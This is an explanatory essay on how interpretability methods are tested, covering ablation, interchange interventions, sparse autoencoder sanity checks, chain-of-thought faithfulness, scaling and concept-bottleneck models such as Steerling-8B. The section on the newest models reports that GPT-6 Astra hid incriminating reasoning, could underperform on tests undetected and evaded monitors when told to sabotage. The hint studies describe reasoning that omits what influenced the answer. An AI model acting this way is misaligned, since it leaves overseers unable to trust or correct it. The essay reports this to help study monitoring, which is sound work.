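Ablation can make a part of the network seem less or more important than it is. In the example above, switching off A changes nothing, so A looks useless although it is active and sufficient. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name task had the same effect. Ablation can also damage the output when the part has little to do with the task. For example, if a part adds a constant amount to every activation, setting it to zero may disrupt every later layer. Replacing the part with its average value avoids this error, but the results still depend on how the part is ablated.

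Ablation also doesn't reveal what the part does. A radio falls silent if someone removes the battery, but the battery contains no music.

### Intervention with a predicted result

A stricter test is to predict what the output will change to. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an "interchange intervention", in which researchers run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. If the explanation is that these activations store a certain intermediate result, researchers can use it to predict the exact new output. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. One network in the paper answers every ordinary question correctly but fails some of these tests, so the proposed explanation is wrong even though it matches the network's behaviour.

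Passing the test is strong evidence that the chosen activations carry the intermediate result and that later parts of the network can use it. Good examples are Feucht and colleagues' experiment with months, where Llama output 14 instead of February, and the replaced states in the Dallas prompt.

The test becomes much weaker if researchers can use any mathematical function to connect the explanation to the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network, some such function connects the two. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible function can then do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, by identifying the input from the activations, calculating the algorithm's answer, and writing in activations that produce it.

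In experiments, the researchers reached nearly perfect accuracy even on networks with random weights, including on the name task. Their functions also worked on test data not used in the search, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem. Limiting the search to linear functions helps if the network stores its intermediate results linearly. The non-linear methods that did best at finding intermediate results in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also call for caution, because some of their advantage may come from extra flexibility.

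An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, even though the explanation doesn't describe how the model produced its original output.

### Comparison with a random baseline

If an explanation fits a trained network better than a random one, the result depends on training. The explanation may still be wrong, because many false explanations can also fit a trained network.

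Researchers can make part of the method random instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with restricted ones, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In one restricted version, the feature directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder weights kept theirs, so chance largely determined which texts activated a feature. In a third, the feature directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Training adjusted everything else as usual.

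| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Handicapped dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A dictionary can therefore do well on all four standard measures without having found the model's own features. However, the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore change those features substantially, so their good scores are weaker evidence against ordinary dictionaries than the good scores of features that training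 couldn't change at all.

The result of the saliency test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. A method that had failed the original test now passed, because its maps for trained networks highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from its maps for random networks. In a picture with one object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight much the same area, so the original test could reject a method that works.

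### Prediction on unseen inputs

If a description of a neuron predicts which new texts will activate it, the description has captured more than the examples it was written from. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses this test to compare an ordinary small language model with one in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. GPT-4o mini described 100 neurons from each model, then tried to sort 20 new texts per neuron into the 10 that activated it and the 10 that didn't.

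| Model | Texts sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Ordinary model | 56.5% |
| Ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one | 66.7% |
| Sparse model | 86.6% |

The 56.5% is far below the 95% that Tigges and colleagues reported for neurons in a much larger model, but the gap may come from how the descriptions were produced. Tigges and colleagues used agents that ran experiments on each neuron, while GPT-4o mini was given only the texts that activated the neuron most. A low score can result from a poor description, so it doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple meaning.

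A high score can also mislead, because this test favoured texts with strong activations. When Huben and colleagues tested descriptions on random passages alone, without adding those that activated a feature most, their features' scores dropped considerably, though they still did better than the alternatives.

Prediction also says nothing about causes, as the largest-city rule for capitals showed.

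### Planted ground truth

Researchers can also build a test case with a known explanation and check whether a method finds it. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, all with the correct number of features.

A good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the true features. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, and one found only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which allows exactly 20 active features in each case, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type now recovered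 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

The artificial activations in a planted test can differ from those in a real model. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, reading an absent feature produces a typical error of √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with 0.19 in the earlier calculation for Apertus 70B. The artificial activations are much more crowded, which may make the features harder to recover. They are also built as sums of separate directions, and researchers are still trying to find out whether activations in language models have this structure. Success on a planted test shows that a method can work, but failure is more informative if the test is easy.

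*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, gives an easy way to catch a false explanation. It uses image classifiers whose output cannot depend on certain parts of a picture, so any explanation that gives those parts importance must be wrong. Most methods in a popular family of saliency maps made this mistake. This kind of test requires knowing only one thing that cannot be part of the true explanation, rather than the complete explanation.

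### The model's own explanation

Most people learn why a model gave an answer by asking it or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and never see a saliency map or a circuit. Both kinds of explanation can differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model that adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles may well write that it carried the 1, because that is the method in its training text.

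Researchers test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes six types of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. They include claims that the answer came from a Stanford professor, from the model itself in an earlier conversation, or from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

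Suppose a model gets 100 questions with a hint and switches to the hinted answer on 40. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on the answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found rates as low as 25% for some types of hint in tests of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

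A later study extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights and found that they acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines this gap, hypothesizing that models mention hints mainly in the reasoning and seldom in the answer alone. If so, someone who reads only the final answer would miss many of the hints that influenced it. But the earlier comparison counted keywords, and a model whose reasoning contains the word "professor" may be rejecting the professor's advice.

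Researchers disagree about how much these rates reveal about faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider an answer it had overlooked. The reasons it then writes down may cause it to choose that answer, even though the explanation is incomplete without the hint. Models also sometimes mention a hint while checking an answer that the hint did not influence.

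Checking whether a model mentions a hint isn't enough to tell whether its explanation is true, so *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes measuring how the written reasoning affects the answer. Researchers take reasoning that a model wrote with a hint, cut it off at different points, and have the model complete it many times without the hint. In an invented example, a model without a hint chooses answer C 10% of the time. It chooses C 20% of the time when given the first sentence of the hinted reasoning, and 70% when given the first five. The written sentences then carry much of the hint's influence, even if each looks harmless. If the share stayed at 10% until the last sentence, the reasoning before it would have contributed little.

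A model's written reasoning sometimes comes after its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites experiments in which researchers used probes to show that models had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. Such reasoning can show how the answer is justified without showing how the model reached it.

### Written reasoning in the newest models

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has better control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The model's system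 card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning, across most output lengths.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and concludes that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But when a model can choose what to reveal, its written reasoning is weaker evidence, even if the model behaves well, because harmless-looking text no longer rules out much.

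Newer models also solve more problems without written reasoning, which Lindsey gave as one reason for the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. For these problems, researchers have to study the activations, and what they find there is hard to test.

### Can a model report its internal states?

A model's statements about itself aren't always invented. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

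A convincing test of introspection requires researchers to know one of the model's internal states independently of its reports. They could create such a state by adding a direction that represents coffee to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. The model would have to name coffee before writing anything about it, since otherwise it could infer the state from its own text. It would also have to answer "no" when researchers hadn't changed its activations.

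Passing would show only that a model can report a state present at the time. To explain why it switched to the professor's answer, the model would need information about how the hint affected its computation and what it would have answered without the hint. Researchers can find out the latter by removing the hint and asking again.

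## Do models become harder to explain as they grow?

Researchers have tested most interpretability methods on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while companies often use much larger ones. If explanations get harder to find as models grow, results from small models make the problem look easier than it is. But several things can change with size, and some may change without the others.

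A larger model has more parts, so a complete description takes longer even if every part is simple. Each part might also become harder to describe, for example if neurons had more unrelated functions. The model's concepts might also become less like ours, so that a part does one consistent thing that nobody has a word for. A model with a billion neurons for a billion recognisable objects would take a long time to explain, but each neuron would be easy to understand. A small model that relied on something no person had ever noticed would be harder to understand, even though its description would be shorter.

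### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In 2023, the best-known circuits came from models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the methods used to find them also work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They used four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from biology to accounting. They studied only how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, not how it identifies that answer.

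Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do this at all. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model encodes some of the correct answers but can't select the matching letters. Scaling up therefore added a behaviour that needs its own explanation. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lack this skill mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the skill is hard to learn.

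The researchers calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward part directly raises the score of the correct letter compared with the other three. Just 45 parts, 32 of them attention heads, supply 80% of the total increase. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from another question, the model mostly gave that question's correct letter.

Those 32 heads are 0.6% of Chinchilla's 5,120. The name circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, or 18% of the total. The number of heads that matter for one narrow behaviour is therefore similar in the two models, although Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters. The comparison somewhat understates the size of Chinchilla's circuit, because the 45 parts are only its last stage and the earlier stages remain largely unknown.

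Describing what the heads do was harder than finding them. When the right answer is C, some heads collect information from the text of that answer, and "correct letter" heads then attend to the label C and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the correct letter heads identify C by its position as the third item in the list. They built a simplified version of these heads that used only three dimensions to determine where to attend, and it did as well as the original on ordinary questions. But when the labels were random letters, such as O, E, B and P, it recovered only a third to a half of the original's performance. The heads seem to depend partly on an option's position and partly on the specific letters A to D.

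Other parts of the model follow no clear method. Some attention heads attend mostly to the same letter whichever answer is right. The two parts with the largest direct effect mattered much less when the researchers replaced their outputs, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They call the work "very labor intensive" and say the results were at times contradictory.

The study shows that researchers can locate the parts behind a behaviour in a model of this size. Whether the model's size made those parts harder to describe remains unclear, since partial explanations and unexplained side effects also occur in GPT-2 small.

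### Larger vision models were no easier

There was reason to hope that larger models would be easier to explain, since a network with more neurons has less need to store several features in each, and image models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters.

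Crowd workers saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit of a model and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. After excluding careless workers, the researchers had about 76,000 answers on 767 units. When the examples were ordinary photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model's units were easier to judge than those of GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), the oldest of the nine models, and the units of two of the newest designs were slightly harder. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million didn't make units easier to judge either.

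Even the 80% was an overestimate of how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures had the most extreme activations in the collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with pictures from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These still activated the unit more strongly than almost any other picture, but accuracy fell sharply.

The result is weak evidence about very large models, because the largest of the nine has less than 1/700 as many parameters as Apertus 70B and the models also differ in design. Cammarata later kept the design fixed across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in larger versions covered narrower concepts, which should make them easier to name. Together, the two studies suggest that design matters more than size for how readable a network's neurons are.

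### What it would cost to describe every part

The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters, but the number of possible connections between neurons grows faster. If engineers double both the number of layers and their width, a model has about 4 times as many neurons, 8 times as many parameters and 16 times as many pairs of neurons in different layers. Real models roughly follow this pattern:

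| | Largest GPT-2 | Apertus 70B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 70 billion | 47 times |
| Neurons | 307,200 | 3,440,640 | 11 times |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 46 billion | 5.8 trillion | 127 times |

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would take more than 200,000 human answers and cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. At the same price, testing every neuron in Apertus would take about 100 million answers and cost about $12 million. That price covers testing whether people can recognise what activates a neuron, but not writing the description.

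AI agents can do most of this work, and the savings depend on how many experiments they run on each neuron. If an agent uses 50,000 tokens to test and describe one neuron, at $1 per million tokens, each neuron costs 5 cents. Covering all of Apertus would then cost about $172,000, roughly a seventieth of the price of the human test. Ten times as many experiments would still cost under $2 million, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. At 5 cents per feature, describing a dictionary with a billion features would cost $50 million, not counting the cost of training the dictionary.

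People would still have to check the agents' work, but they could check a sample. Testing 1,000 randomly chosen neurons would cost about $3,600 in a model of any size and would estimate the share of accurate descriptions to within about 3 percentage points. But if only ten neurons out of 3.4 million matter for some harmful behaviour, the sample will almost certainly miss all of them.

Checking the connections between parts is expensive even with agents. At a hundredth of a cent per pair, checking every pair in Apertus would cost about $580 million. Most pairs don't affect any given answer, so researchers would first discard the weak ones using calculations that take little compute. But Turner and colleagues showed in their work on interference that a connection can look strong in the weights and still do nothing useful. Agents have made the growing number of parts much less of an obstacle,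 but explaining how the parts work together still gets harder as models grow.

### A model that has to use named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, is the strongest evidence that models need not become harder to explain as they grow. The company trained it to pass its predictions through named concepts, instead of studying a finished model. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to training data. Madsen and colleagues gave a full account in August.

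Steerling adapts the concept bottleneck from image classification. Most of the model is a fairly ordinary transformer, except that it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 rather than always writing from left to right. Just before the output, an extra module splits the vector h at each position into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, whose names come from Guide Labs' Atlas. The part u is a similar sum for 101,196 further concepts that the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. A token's score is calculated by multiplying h by a fixed list of weights for that token and adding up the results, so the score also splits into three parts that add up exactly. For the token "Paris", the split might look like this, with invented numbers:

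| Source | Activation | Effect on "Paris" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| "Capital cities" | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "Tourism" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Discovered concepts, together | | | 1.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.5 |
| Total score | | | 5.0 |

Removing "France" at this point lowers the score to exactly 3.2. No sparse autoencoder can give such an exact result for an ordinary model, because its features only approximate the activations. But the total would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because the residual, like the error terms in attribution graphs, by definition contains everything the concepts leave out.

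To give the concepts their meaning, Guide Labs trained the model to detect them. Atlas labels whole passages but doesn't mark which token expresses a concept, so the model has to detect it in at least one place in the passage. The probability that it does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the concept's activations at the tokens that count for training. For three tokens with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Further penalties push the discovered concepts to rebuild what the labelled ones leave out, without repeating them. Training also randomly removes the residual some of the time, which discourages the model from relying on it.

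The discovered concepts have no names at first. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes identifying each one by the words whose scores it raises most. This works for concepts tied to particular words, but probably less well for something like a step in an argument.

### Training at different sizes

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and masked-token models, each with and without the concept module. The underlying transformers ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers then compared how fast the loss fell as they used more computation in training.

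Ten times as much compute reduced the loss of next-token models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For masked-token models, the reductions were 11% and 15%. The extra loss from adding concepts therefore didn't grow over this range, and Madsen and colleagues describe it as a small, fixed offset. They warn that the faster improvement with concepts is partly misleading because all the models use the same concept library, which makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters and so limits its performance. The library accounts for only about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would fall below 1% in the largest models.

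They also tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute. From the smaller models they predicted values for Steerling:

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
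| Share of the score from concepts, not the residual | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Match between a concept's top words and its name (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

These results count against the idea that interpretability must get worse as models grow. No earlier work offers comparable measurements on models that differ mainly in scale. Measuring models of several sizes is also more useful than measuring a single large one, because other developers can test the predicted trends.

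### How much the measures show

Guide Labs defined these four measures to test the properties it had trained for. Three correspond closely to penalties used in training, so more training should improve them. Nothing in training directly rewards the fourth, the match with names. However, that measure depends on a language model's ratings, and Madsen and colleagues find that it improves mainly with the amount of training text rather than the number of parameters.

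The share of the score that comes from concepts counts labelled and discovered concepts together, so a high share does not mean that concepts named in advance supply most of the score. Suppose that, for one token, the labelled concepts contribute 0.5, the discovered ones 3.0 and the residual 0.5. The share is 3.5 / 4.0, or 87.5%, almost the same as Steerling's, but the labelled concepts supply only an eighth of the total.

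The detection error is also hard to interpret. If a passage has ten of the 33,732 labels and all labels are equally common, a model that ignored the text and always guessed the average frequency would have an error of about 0.0027. Steerling's error of 0.002 is not much lower, because predicting that a concept is absent is almost always right.

Steerling's overlap between labelled and discovered concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. That is better than the prediction based on compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which considers parameters and training tokens separately and fits the smaller models better. Instruction training then nearly doubled the overlap.

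Within each model family, the compute budgets of the scaling runs differ by a factor of only 17 or 31. The abstract's claim that the results hold over three orders of magnitude of compute depends on counting Steerling itself, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. Steerling's loss was 2.72 instead of the predicted 2.61, so it typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than expected. That is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation, but it was tested on only one model, and Guide Labs has no results for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

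Even a perfect score on all four measures would leave most of Steerling unexplained. The module shows which concepts raised the score of "Paris" but not how the 32 layers before it activated "France". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, promising answers to specified questions about an output, not an understanding of every neuron and attention head. To link an output to training data, Steerling finds passages with similar representations in the model, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages influenced the output.

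The explanation is also long. After the base model's final stage of training, each token's score uses up to 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts, so a 500-token answer can have 80,000 contributions before they are added up by passage.

### Do the concepts drive the decisions?

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is too strong, because changing a concept's activation in the module changes the scores by a known amount. But a concept can have an effect for reasons not reflected in its name. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. An explanation that mentioned only sports would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept but still mislead the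 reader.

Early steering tests support a weaker version of the objection. Knowing a concept's name and exact contribution did not automatically let people control it. Late in the first stage of training, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and checked whether the text changed to match. For roughly a third of the concepts, the module's own activation stayed near zero however much of the direction they added. Steering expressed concepts somewhat more strongly than asking for them in the prompt, but it made the text much less fluent. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes, and both scores improved.

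### The price in performance

On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling averages 51.6%. Six open models of similar size average 57.8%, which puts Steerling about 11% lower, in line with the paper's figure of roughly 10%. The gap is wider after instruction training, which is the form most people use:

| | Steerling | Average of the other models | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, seven benchmarks | 51.6% | 57.8% | 67.3% |
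| After instruction training, six benchmarks | 33.6% | 45.4% | 55.4% |

In the second row, Steerling is 26% below the average. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts rather than shorter training. Some of it also comes from training text that contained little mathematics and code, and from a schedule that masked too many tokens, which lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best until later training restored it. A fairer comparison would be with an 8-billion-parameter model that had the same data and training but no concepts.

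One experiment does isolate some of the accuracy lost by making a model easier to explain. Madsen and colleagues took a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and removed the residual, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The 135,000 concepts evidently left out some of what the model needed, even though three quarters of them were learned in training rather than set in advance.

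### Models with mostly zero weights

In 2025, OpenAI researchers simplified a network's connections instead of naming its concepts. In Apertus, each neuron takes all 8,192 numbers in the residual stream as input. If training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, a neuron might have only eight inputs, so a researcher who wants to know why it is active has only eight connections to follow.

Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people can often fully understand the resulting circuits with a day's work. The circuits also pass a stricter test than the one used for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole training text, rather than over similar prompts. Averages over similar prompts can preserve information about the task, such as the fact that the answer should be a name, which can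 make an incomplete circuit look better than it is.

Limiting a model's connections adds much more computation than Steerling's method does. The model has to be far larger to reach the same ability, and graphics processors are much better at multiplying full tables of numbers than scattered ones. Gao accepts that the method can't itself scale to the strongest models. Neurons chosen at random from the whole network are much less clear than those in the published circuits, so even models with few connections aren't readable throughout.

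A sparse model shows how a few parts produce a simple behaviour from start to finish, while Steerling shows which concepts are present at one late point in a much more capable model. Gao suggests training a sparse model to imitate an existing one on a single narrow kind of text, or making only part of a network sparse. Researchers could then avoid the computation needed to train a complete sparse model, but they would need a separate sparse model for each kind of behaviour they wanted to explain.

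### Concepts that people lack

If a model uses a concept that no person has, a better list of names wouldn't help explain it. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks physicists may soon face this problem. He expects computers to find solutions that physicists can no longer understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

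Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people a network's concepts instead of translating them into concepts people already have. She used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Chess grandmasters solved puzzles on board positions that involved AlphaZero's concepts, without any verbal explanation. This method follows a principle from education that people learn best from material just beyond what they can already do.

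The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they could put some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves into words. According to Newsroom America, it is difficult to judge how fully they understood them. A player can choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason. A stronger test would use positions in which AlphaZero's idea and the nearest human idea lead to different moves.

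The AlphaZero experiment shows that people can understand an unfamiliar concept, at least if they are lifelong experts in the subject. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, since AlphaZero's ideas probably differ from ours mainly because it never learned from human games. A language model learns from human writing, which may keep its concepts closer to ours even as it grows. There are signs of change with size. For example, Grosse and colleagues found that influential training passages become more abstract in larger models, but people could recognise the themes that connected those passages.

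Suitable exercises are harder to find outside chess, because most scientific questions have no obvious equivalent of a best move that a program can check. Scientists also have to explain their methods to colleagues, so a physicist who had learned by practice to pick the right solution would still need to be able to say why it was right.
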